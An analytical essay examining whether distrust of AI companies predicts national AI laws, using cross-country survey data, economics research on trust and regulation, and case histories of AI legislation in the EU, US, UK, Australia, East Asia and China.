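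Using a 2006 survey of 28 former communist countries, Aghion and colleagues found that people who distrusted foreign companies were eight percentage points more likely than others to prefer a planned economy to a market one. The difference was four points for people who distrusted others in general and three for those who distrusted the government. Preferring a planned economy is very different from wanting an AI law, but the result suggests that distrust of foreign firms can matter more than distrust of people in general.

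### Which kind of trust matters

Trust in other people, in companies and in government could affect the demand for rules differently. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, point out that people who distrust strangers also tend to distrust officials. Such people might want rules because they expect businesses to cheat, or oppose them because they expect regulators to cheat.

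Pitlik and Kouba used survey data from more than 100,000 people in 37 EU and OECD countries to test how trust in strangers affects support for government intervention. They found that the effect depends on how much confidence people have in the state and in companies. If the same holds for AI, a trusting country could want strict AI law because its people trust their regulator more than the AI companies.

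Czeglédi (2022) analyzed many countries and survey years in *Why does the confidence in companies* and found that people with less confidence in companies want more regulation, but confidence in the government makes no clear difference. Czeglédi suggests that people judge companies by their intentions and overlook how regulation can fail. Economists call this the nirvana fallacy, because it compares real markets with an ideal government.

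Aghion and colleagues' study found a similar pattern among individuals. People with no confidence in companies scored 0.2 points higher than others in the same country on a ten-point scale of wanting the government to take more responsibility for people's welfare. Having no confidence in civil servants made no clear difference. The effect for companies is small, though, and the question isn't about regulation.

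Czeglédi also found that confidence in companies has a larger effect in individualist countries. Bullock and colleagues linked distrust of AI companies to support for restrictions in the United States, which usually ranks among the most individualist countries. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link across seven countries that included China and India. Differences in individualism might be another reason why their results differ.

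Trust may also affect how extreme people's views are. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) studied up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that trusting people had more moderate opinions about government intervention. Distrustful people could therefore be more likely to want either a ban on AI or no rules at all, which a national average would hide.

The direction of causation is also disputed. Pinotti (2012), in *Trust, Regulation and Market Failures*, argues that it runs mainly from worries about business to regulation. Heavily regulated countries have more harmful side effects from business and more unofficial economic activity, but regulation is no longer linked to these problems once Pinotti accounts for trust. This suggests that distrust came first and regulation was a response to it.

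Calcagno and Jackson object that Aghion and colleagues rely on comparing countries at one point in time. Their own paper, *Social Trust and Regulation*, instead follows the United States from 1972 to 2017 to test whether changes in trust come before changes in regulation, or the reverse. This test cannot prove causation, since a third factor could affect one before the other.

Calcagno and Jackson (2026) found in *Social trust and markets* that among Americans under 42, increases in regulation came before declines in trust. In the full sample, however, faster growth in trust went with slightly faster growth in regulation. Comparisons between countries show the opposite pattern, so a change in trust within one country may not affect its laws as those comparisons suggest.

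Regulation may also reflect what companies want. Czeglédi describes a long line of research in which existing firms seek rules that protect them from competitors. For example, requiring 15 steps to open a bakery protects existing bakeries from new ones. AI laws could attract support for similar reasons if large labs can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. So even if countries with less trust had stricter AI laws, that would be weak evidence that public opinion had produced those laws.

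### Company trust and AI law in 21 countries

Nobody appears to have published a version of Aghion and colleagues' test for AI law. A simple one is possible with Ipsos's 2026 figures on whether people trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. The table gives each country's legal position in early 2026, just before Ipsos ran its survey in March and April.

| Country or group | National or EU-wide general AI law in early 2026 | Trust companies that use AI with their data (%) |
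|---|---|---|
| India | None | 74 |
| China | Partial: binding rules for particular kinds of AI | 73 |
| Thailand | None | 69 |
| Ten EU members (average) | In force | 44 |
| Brazil | None | 43 |
| South Korea | In force | 36 |
| United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (average) | None | 35 |
| Japan | Partial: a general law without penalties | 30 |

The group averages are simple means of Ipsos's national figures, so a small country counts as much as a large one. Countries labeled "None" have no general AI law, but all of them have other laws that apply to AI, such as privacy or consumer protection rules, and some US states have passed AI laws.

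Trust in AI companies is about the same in countries with a general AI law as in countries with none, which is not what we would expect if distrust led to strict law. The ten EU members and South Korea, which have general laws, average about 43%, against 45% for the eight countries with no general law. The two countries with partial laws, China and Japan, are near opposite ends of the table.

The two-point difference depends heavily on a few countries. Brazil and Thailand have both worked on general AI bills. Moving Brazil into the group with a law would hardly change the averages, but moving Thailand instead would put that group about four points ahead. Since moving one country can reverse the difference, it isn't evidence of a relationship between trust and AI law.

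The averages are similar partly because India and Thailand, which are poorer and much more trusting than the others, raise the average for countries without a law. The five English-speaking countries are a closer comparison for the EU, and their trust is nine points lower. Canada (27%) is almost as distrustful as France (26%), but only France has a general AI law.

Trust also varies more within the EU than between most of these groups. It is 35 points higher in Italy than in France, although the AI Act applies to both. Italy added its own AI law in 2025 although most Italians trust companies that use AI, so a country can pass such a law without most of its people distrusting those companies.

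The Melbourne and KPMG study, which asked about big technology companies, gives no better support for a link between low trust and strict AI law. New Zealand, which ranked lowest, had no general AI law when the study took place, and neither did China, India, Nigeria, Egypt or Saudi Arabia, which ranked highest.

### Trust in regulators and AI law

Perhaps governments pass AI laws where people trust them to regulate AI well. Pew's and Ipsos's 2025 surveys often give different results for this trust, so the test needs to use both. The next table covers nine countries that appear in both surveys. Its EU group is Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.

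| Survey of trust in people's own country or government to regulate AI | Five EU members, under a general AI law (average, %) | Australia, Canada, United Kingdom and United States, without one (average, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Pew 2025 | 57 | 58 |
| Ipsos 2025 | 47 | 39 |

Ipsos's figures put the EU members eight points ahead, which gives the prediction some support, but Pew's show no difference between the groups. Adding France and Greece to Pew's EU group would lower its average to 51%, below that of the English-speaking countries.

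Trust in the national government also predicts poorly how strict a country's AI law is. In Pew's survey, 70% of Germans and 22% of Greeks trust their own country to regulate AI, yet the EU's AI Act applies in both countries. Trust in Canada (64%) and Australia (65%) is close to Germany's, but neither has a general AI law.

The EU, rather than Germany or Greece, passed the AI Act, so trust in the EU might be a better measure. Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 54% of people in the nine EU countries they surveyed trusted the EU to regulate AI. That is lower than the share of Canadians and Australians who trust their own countries to do so. By either measure, Canadians and Australians, who have no general AI law, have at least as much confidence in their lawmakers as most Europeans do.

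The gap between trust in governments and trust in companies also predicts AI law poorly. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, people trusted governments over companies by a wider margin in Australia and Canada than in Germany or South Korea, and in Italy they trusted companies slightly more. Yet Italy is covered by a general AI law, and Australia and Canada are not.

### Few decisions and many possible causes

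The main weakness of these comparisons is that they count ten EU members separately, although the EU made one decision about AI law for all 27. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the EU counts once, its 44% and South Korea's 36% average 40%, five points below the figure for countries with no general law. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is based on decisions by only two legislatures.

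Only the EU and South Korea have a general AI law, and two cases are hardly enough for any test. Even if they had lower trust than all eight countries without such a law, that would happen by chance once in 45 times if trust had nothing to do with law. The best possible result would therefore be only moderately convincing, and the actual result is much less clear. Aghion and colleagues, by comparison, had 57 countries, most of which had made their own rules for opening a business.

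The surveys were also taken too late to show whether trust shaped the law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so what people told Ipsos in 2026 can't have influenced the proposal. People's views may have changed in between because of the law or products such as ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. A better test would use trust measured before each government started drafting its law.

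A country's income may affect both trust and law. People in poorer countries tend to trust AI companies more, and their governments may have fewer officials to enforce a complicated AI law. Comparing only rich countries reduces this problem but leaves even fewer lawmakers to compare.

A government may also be reluctant to restrict companies that employ its citizens and pay its taxes. The United States, which has the most frontier labs, has no general national AI law. But this reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because New Zealand has no such law either, and it has no comparable industry to protect.

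Another problem is that the Ipsos question is about personal data, which the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand protect through privacy laws. A person worried about data might see no need for a new AI law, while someone who trusts companies with data might still want one because of deepfakes or job losses.

Finally, a count of laws doesn't measure how strict they are or whether anyone enforces them. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, but its government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. China has no general AI law, but companies there must obey binding rules on generative AI and recommendation algorithms. A company might find the Chinese rules stricter, even though only South Korea counts as having a general law. Aghion and colleagues could use a more detailed measure, the number of steps each country required. An equivalent for AI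 would need to compare companies' duties and the penalties they face in practice.

### Whether law has raised trust

Passing a law could also change trust. In Aghion and colleagues' model, regulation lowers trust because it gives dishonest people more opportunities to profit. They tested the model on the former communist countries, where governments gave up most of their control over business around 1990. The model also predicts that giving up this control in a distrustful country makes corruption worse and reduces trust further.

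The evidence partly supports this. In a later survey, 81% of households in these countries said corruption had grown since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose about 12 points more there than in the OECD countries. Distrust of companies and of other people also rose more, but those differences could be due to chance. The economies of these countries had collapsed over the same period, and most had changed their system of government, so it's hard to know how much the change in regulation contributed. It's even harder to infer from their experience how a new AI law would affect a functioning market economy.

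Regulation could also lower trust in government when people disagree about how serious a problem is, according to a theory in *Externalities and Distrust* by Daniele, Martinangeli and colleagues. Those who are most worried blame the government for being too lenient, while those who are less worried object to the rules, so a compromise can lose the trust of both groups. The theory seems likely to apply to AI, since Americans already disagree about whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough.

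An AI law can reassure people directly only if they know about it, and most don't. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of people weren't aware of any AI law in their country. Many of them lived in countries with no general AI law, but the study also included many EU countries, where the AI Act had been in force since August 2024. A law that people haven't heard of could still make companies behave better, which might gradually raise trust.

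People's opinions of existing safeguards also have little to do with whether their country has a general AI law. Only 23% of people in Finland and 26% in Sweden thought current safeguards were adequate to make AI safe, compared with 69% in China. Finland and Sweden were under the AI Act, while China had narrower rules. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the state, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

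The timing explains some of the dissatisfaction in Finland and Sweden. The study ended in mid-January 2025 and the AI Act's first bans didn't apply until February, so Finns and Swedes were judging a law that companies didn't yet have to follow and that respondents may not have heard of. Repeating the question now would be more informative.

The Nordic countries are among the most trusting in the World Values Survey and place few restrictions on opening a business, yet most Finns and Swedes don't think the rules on AI are good enough. This is surprising if trusting people want fewer rules. Pitlik and Kouba's work suggests one possible reason, that people can trust each other and their government without trusting companies. Finns and Swedes may also just have high standards for regulation in general.

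There is no sign yet that general AI laws have raised trust in AI companies. Ipsos's yearly figures show no clear trend in trust in Italy or South Korea, although South Korea's law had been in force only about two months at the time of the 2026 survey. A clearer test would compare EU members with the United Kingdom over several years, as regulators start to investigate companies and impose fines.

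## How AI law was made where few people trust AI companies

People in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and South Korea are, on average, wary of AI companies, but their AI laws are very different. The EU and South Korea have general AI laws, although the EU has postponed much of its own. The US Congress has argued mostly about whether states may regulate AI. British governments have promised a bill since 2024 without introducing one, and Australia proposed mandatory rules and then dropped them.

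Politicians in several of these places cited public distrust, usually as an obstacle to the use of AI, and they used this argument to justify strict laws, mild laws and no law. The attention an issue was getting is a better guide than distrust to what they did, at least for narrow rules.

### The European Union

The AI Act began as a project of officials. Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI in July 2019, while seeking the presidency of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission published a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. Most surveys of trust in AI companies came after that release.

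The Commission did have some evidence of what people wanted. In a 2017 EU survey, 88% of respondents said that robots and AI required careful management. Of the 1,215 respondents to the white paper, 42% asked for a new regulatory framework and only 3% considered existing law fully sufficient. But they had chosen to take part, and many were companies, public bodies and campaign groups, so their answers are weak evidence of public opinion.

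The legal case for the act rested on the single market. Without an EU-wide law, the 27 member states might each have written their own, and a company selling one product across Europe would have had to comply with all of them. The European Commission also hoped for influence abroad, and its official overview, *AI Act*, still lists a leading global role for Europe among the law's effects.

Public attention rose sharply after ChatGPT was released, halfway through the negotiations. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission's proposal had not specifically covered. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, both young companies building such models, stood to bear the cost of binding duties. The compromise kept binding duties but applied the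 heaviest only to the most capable models, and Parliament passed the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

Parliament presented the act as a response to proposals that the Conference on the Future of Europe had gathered from panels of citizens. The conference ended in May 2022, a year after the Commission proposed the law, so it may have influenced amendments but can't have prompted the decision to legislate.

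In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying and simplifying parts of the act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), presents them as support for companies that have to comply. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

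The official reason was largely practical. Companies were waiting for technical standards that would tell them how to comply, and the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, points instead to the talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" that surrounded the package. Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, considers most of the changes cosmetic.

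The omnibus also made the law stricter in one respect. From December 2026, it bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people.

The delays did not cover general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of companies that provide them. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

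### The United States

Congress made its first serious attempt at AI law largely out of public view. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" where technology executives met senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that the resulting report emphasised funding for AI and included little about guardrails. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk systems and personal data all failed. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected to the format at the time, think secrecy also contributed, because neither the press nor the public learned enough about the proposals to push for them.

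Republicans then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Technology companies and the White House wanted a single national approach. State attorneys general, several Republican governors and child safety campaigners objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to override state law since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

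The states had meanwhile passed the country's main rules for frontier labs. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy lobbying by AI companies. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large frontier labs to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Newsom said it would build public trust.

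New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which also requires safety plans and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law, with maximum fines of $3 million instead of $30 million.

Federal lawmakers returned to the subject in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. An AI safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too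 little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk-management plens, independent audits and incident reports, and larger developers would have greater duties. The sponsors cite catastrophic risk, American leadership and the wish to avoid a patchwork of state rules as reasons for the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

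In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that this had made some lawmakers pay attention, and that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune might introduce a bill within a week. Later that month, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that no committee would act before the November elections.

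Democrats won both chambers in those elections, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to both candidates that Americans were "desperately looking to Washington for leadership" on AI, and asked for a plan to regulate it from the first day. He also suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the harm their products cause (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Of the politicians in these five cases, Hickenlooper appealed most directly to public opinion as a reason to regulate AI companies, and he did so just after an election in which AI had been prominent.

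### The United Kingdom

Labour won a large majority in Britain in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the pledge in vaguer terms in that month's King's Speech, which sets out its plans, but no bill followed. In February 2025, the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the legislation partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. That June they put it off again in favour of a broader bill that would also deal with copyright.

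Pressure on ministers grew in September 2026, when more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that the government had also not signed a declaration led by Finland that called for human control of AI and mandatory checks before release.

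Burnham wanted countries to agree on principles for AI first, and a British bill would have to wait until they did. He told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, hours after Trump had promised the same audience that he would resist attempts to rein in AI (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). On 30 November, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would pursue this through its 2027 G20 presidency.

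The evidence Burnham gave a parliamentary committee that day came from experts. In the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham quotes a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. Polls would also have supported a bill, since most people in Britain had said laws would make them more comfortable with AI. Relations with Washington and hopes of investment seem to have mattered more.

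### Australia

In January 2024, the Australian government responded to a consultation on safe AI by citing an earlier survey by the Melbourne researchers, in which only a third of Australians thought the country had adequate safeguards. The government concluded that low trust was holding back the use of AI and that high-risk uses needed mandatory rules. It promised a law but later dropped it.

In September 2024, Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, published a paper proposing ten "mandatory guardrails" for developers and users of high-risk AI. They included testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. The paper offered three ways to impose them: changing existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that would amend the others, or passing a single AI act for the whole economy. Husic said people wanted to know there were protections if things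 went wrong.

Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election for reasons of party politics, and the argument shifted to productivity. That August, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. It urged the government to pause the guardrails until it had checked where existing law fell short. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the guardrails, relied on existing laws, and announced an AI safety institute with a budget of about A$30 million.

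Australians still had very little trust in AI companies, but there was a new minister, and the government had changed its view of what AI was worth to the economy.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI law took more than four years to pass. Members of the National Assembly introduced the first bills in 2020. A version that reached an advanced stage in 2023 would have let companies launch AI products first and face regulation later. The National Human Rights Commission and campaign groups objected, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

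The next Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024 with 260 of 264 votes. Twelve days earlier, the same members had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. Few Koreans were probably following AI policy that week, and the near-unanimous vote in such a divided parliament suggests that neither party saw anything in the law to fight over.

Companies had reason to be fairly content with the act. It requires them to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as healthcare and lending, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Much of the text sets out support for the industry, including data centres, training data and start-ups. The full title pairs the development of AI with a "foundation for trust". As in Brussels and Canberra, policymakers expected trust to make people use AI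 more.

Japan, where trust in companies that use AI is even lower than in South Korea, passed a lighter law in May 2025. The AI Promotion Act sets up a national plan and a strategy body led by the prime minister. Companies are expected to cooperate, and the government can investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but the act contains no penalties. The government said the bill was needed because Japan was falling behind in developing and using AI and many of its people were anxious about the technology. The European Commission made a similar argument for the AI Act, which allows fines in the tens of millions of euros.

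### Two accounts of when opinion moves policy

Political scientists have long tried to explain why governments follow public opinion on some issues and not on others. Soroka and Wlezien (2010), in *Degrees of Democracy*, compare the public to a thermostat. Let *D* be the amount of regulation people want and *P* the amount they have. Their demand for more is then

*R* = *D* − *P*

and a responsive government changes policy each year in proportion to the previous year's demand:

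change in *P* = *b* × *R*

Suppose people want regulation at 7 on some scale and have it at 3, so the demand is 4. If *b* is 0.25, policy moves up by 1 in the next year and the demand falls to 3, as a thermostat turns the heating down when the room warms up. Soroka and Wlezien tested this on decades of public spending in the United States, Britain and Canada, and found that budgets followed opinion more closely on prominent subjects than on obscure ones. So *b* depends on how much voters care. If it is close to zero, policy barely changes even when the unmet demand is large.

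*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) examines the same pattern from the side of business, through the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject few voters follow. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. They understood the subject better than politicians did, sat on the working groups that drafted the rules, and supplied much of what the press wrote. These advantages shrink when an issue becomes prominent, because politicians can then win votes by opposing business and have a reason to learn the subject.

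On both accounts, distrust of AI companies should affect law only when enough people are paying attention. When too few are, Soroka and Wlezien expect policy to drift away from public opinion in any direction, while Culpepper expects it to drift towards business.

### Prominent and obscure issues in the same country

Comparing two issues within one country is a fair test of this, because trust in companies is the same for both.

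| | Prominent issue | Outcome | Rules for AI companies generally | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Fake sexual images | Ban on "nudifier" apps, June 2026 | Duties for high-risk AI | Delayed by 12 to 16 months in the same package |
| United States | Data centres near people's homes | Voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local measures, November 2026 | Federal law on frontier labs | None |
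| United Kingdom | Fake sexual images | Offence of creating them in force by early 2026 | Bill on the most powerful models | Promised in 2024, not introduced |
| Australia | Children on social media | Ban for under-16s passed, November 2024 | Mandatory guardrails | Proposed in September 2024, dropped in December 2025 |
| South Korea | Fake sexual images | Viewing and possessing them made a crime, September 2024 | AI Basic Act | Over four years, with low fines |

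The prominent issue led to quick or strict action in all five places. In Australia, the clearest case, the same government proposed AI guardrails and a social media ban within a few months of each other. Both proposals were popular and imposed duties on large technology companies. The ban, which dominated the news, became law before the end of the year. In South Korea, reports in August 2024 that school pupils were making sexual images of their classmates led to a new criminal law within about a month.

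The comparison probably overstates the effect of prominence. Fake sexual images have obvious victims and almost no defenders, and banning them does little harm to the large AI companies. Such rules would be easier to pass than a general AI law even if both got the same attention.

AI companies can also get their way on a prominent issue. In 2025, British musicians and writers campaigned loudly for a law requiring AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. The House of Lords voted for such a requirement several times, but the government used its majority in the Commons to pass its data bill without one, conceding little more than a promise to report on the subject. Despite the publicity, ministers thought the economic cost was too high.

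### How much American voters cared

The United States is where AI has come closest to being a major election issue, but pollsters disagree about how close.

| Poll, autumn 2026 | What it measured | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in the respondent's vote for Congress | 56 |
| NBC News pre-election poll | AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | 3 |
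| Cygnal, a Republican polling firm | AI drove the respondent's vote | 1 |

All three can be right. People can name only one issue as the most important, and in 2026 they usually named the cost of living, but they can call any number of issues a major factor. Wlezien himself warned in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that asking people to name the most important problem is a poor way to measure how much they care about a subject. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that data centres and the cost of living overlapped anyway, since the main complaint about data centres was that they could raise electricity prices.

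The data centre votes are also only indirectly about AI companies. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the law professor Nathaniel Persily linked the anger to long-standing distrust of technology companies, especially social media platforms. The head of Cygnal, which found that AI drove only 1% of votes, said people still put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. But many voters were thinking about water and power bills, and a town can refuse a data centre without affecting how any lab tests its models.

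The industry's election spending also offers evidence about business power when an issue is prominent. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that political groups funded by cryptocurrency and AI companies had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This fits Culpepper's account, but the count combines the two industries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

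The AI groups spent more heavily in the primaries. The two largest networks spent $50.7 million there, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost, which also fits Culpepper's account, since a primary for a single seat attracts far less attention than a general election. However, one race is only weak evidence for that account.

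Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next morning had records favourable to AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Republicans in Congress tend to support data centres, so a bad election for the party would have removed many such members whatever voters thought of AI. *Reason* also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because their opponents had turned against data centres too.

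Politicians did respond to the change in mood. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Federal politicians have changed what they promise but not yet the law. Between 2021 and June 2026, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% to 52%, while Congress passed no general AI law. In the thermostat model this is a growing unmet demand, and the model predicts that Congress will respond if voters keep paying attention. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a much better test of that prediction than any so far.

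Even then, a failure to legislate might have another cause. Soroka and Wlezien studied budgets, which Congress has to set every year. An AI law requires agreement between both chambers and a president who has said he will resist restrictions. If they disagree, the law stays as it is.

### Officials who legislate without public pressure

The EU's AI law is the hardest to explain by either public demand or business influence. Between 2018 and 2021, few Europeans were asking for an AI act and business was well represented in the expert groups, yet the EU ended up with a binding law with large fines. The Commission has the sole right to propose most EU laws and depends little on voters, so it can pursue a project for its own reasons. It also had a recent model in the General Data Protection Regulation, a European law that companies elsewhere had to follow.

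Quiet politics, in which companies shape rules while the public pays little attention, explains the details of the EU AI Act better than it explains why the act exists. Developers of many high-risk systems may check their own compliance, and technical committees on which companies have many seats write the standards that define compliance. In 2022, before most people had heard of OpenAI, the company told EU officials that general-purpose systems such as its own should not automatically count as high-risk, and under the final act they do not. The stricter duties for general-purpose models came from Parliament in 2023, after the subject had become prominent.

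South Korea's law drew just as little public attention as the EU's but was much gentler on companies. So when the public isn't paying attention, officials as well as businesses have room to shape the law, and the outcome depends on what the officials want. Officials in Brussels wanted a common market with a common standard, while those in Seoul wanted a stronger industry.

### Legal tradition and home industry

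The broad division between countries closely matches their legal traditions. For decades, the EU has regulated products by setting essential requirements, asking manufacturers to show that they meet them, and leaving the details to technical standards. The AI Act applies that method to software. South Korea and Japan often pass "basic" or framework laws that set out national plans and leave much of the substance to ministries. English-speaking countries rely more on courts and on separate regulators for each industry, and none of the five rich ones had a general national AI law in early 2026.

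Legal tradition seems to determine the form of a law more than whether one passes. Colorado, which shares the legal tradition of the rest of the United States, passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. The British and Australian governments both announced binding rules but, judging by their own explanations, held back for economic and diplomatic reasons rather than legal ones.

The wish to protect a home industry is a similarly limited explanation. California, home to most American frontier labs, was among the first places to regulate them, while Australia, which has none, struggled to legislate. A home industry does seem to soften laws, though. Newsom vetoed the stricter Californian bill, Hochul cut the fines in New York, and France and Germany fought for lighter obligations when their own companies were at risk.

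Governments without a frontier lab can be just as protective of an industry they hope to attract. Australia wanted the productivity gains, and Britain wanted American investment and goodwill. The EU's delays fit the same pattern. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI, which burden European employers, banks and medical device makers, but kept the rules for general-purpose models, most of which come from American and Chinese companies, on schedule.

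## How AI law was made where most people trust AI companies

China, India and Singapore are among the most trusting countries in the surveys, but they treat AI companies very differently. In China, a company needs state clearance before it offers a chatbot to the public. India has relied on guidelines and existing laws, although its IT minister said in October 2026 that AI now needed its own law. Singapore publishes voluntary frameworks and gives companies free software for testing their models.

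In Singapore, the high trust is clearest for the government, and 81% of people told Ipsos they trusted it to regulate AI. In China and India, trust in companies is also high. The Melbourne and KPMG study found that at least 65% of people in each of the three countries had moderate or high confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest.

### China

China has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the plan for 2025. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies have issued rules for one kind of AI at a time.

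| In force from | What the rules cover | Main duties of companies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Let users switch off personalised feeds, don't use people's habits to charge them unfair prices, register the algorithm |
| January 2023 | Deepfakes and other synthetic media | Label realistic fakes, verify users' identities |
| August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Keep out banned content, use lawful training data, pass a security assessment |
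| September 2025 | AI-generated content | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata |

The labelling rules also require the platforms where people post to check each file for the hidden label and tell viewers whether the content is confirmed, likely or suspected to be AI-generated.

Registration applies to services that could sway public opinion or "mobilise" society, which in practice includes almost any chatbot open to the public. For a recommendation algorithm, the company files a description and its own risk assessment within ten working days of launch. Registering generative AI takes much longer. The company tests its model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its list of blocked keywords and details of its training data. That office runs its own tests and passes the file to Beijing. The process is officially only a filing, but it works like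 a licence. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed it.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets the pass marks. The company draws 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers have to be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It can refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, including ordinary questions about Chinese history and politics, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

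Fines are small. Under the recommendation rules, the maximum is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), less than the maximum in South Korea's AI Basic Act. The CAC's main power is to keep a service off the market or take it down. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it acted against more than 3,500 AI apps and other products.

The official purposes of China's generative AI rules are the healthy development of the technology, national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. The rules also require content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. The same security assessment therefore covers political speech, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so users get consumer protection only together with censorship.

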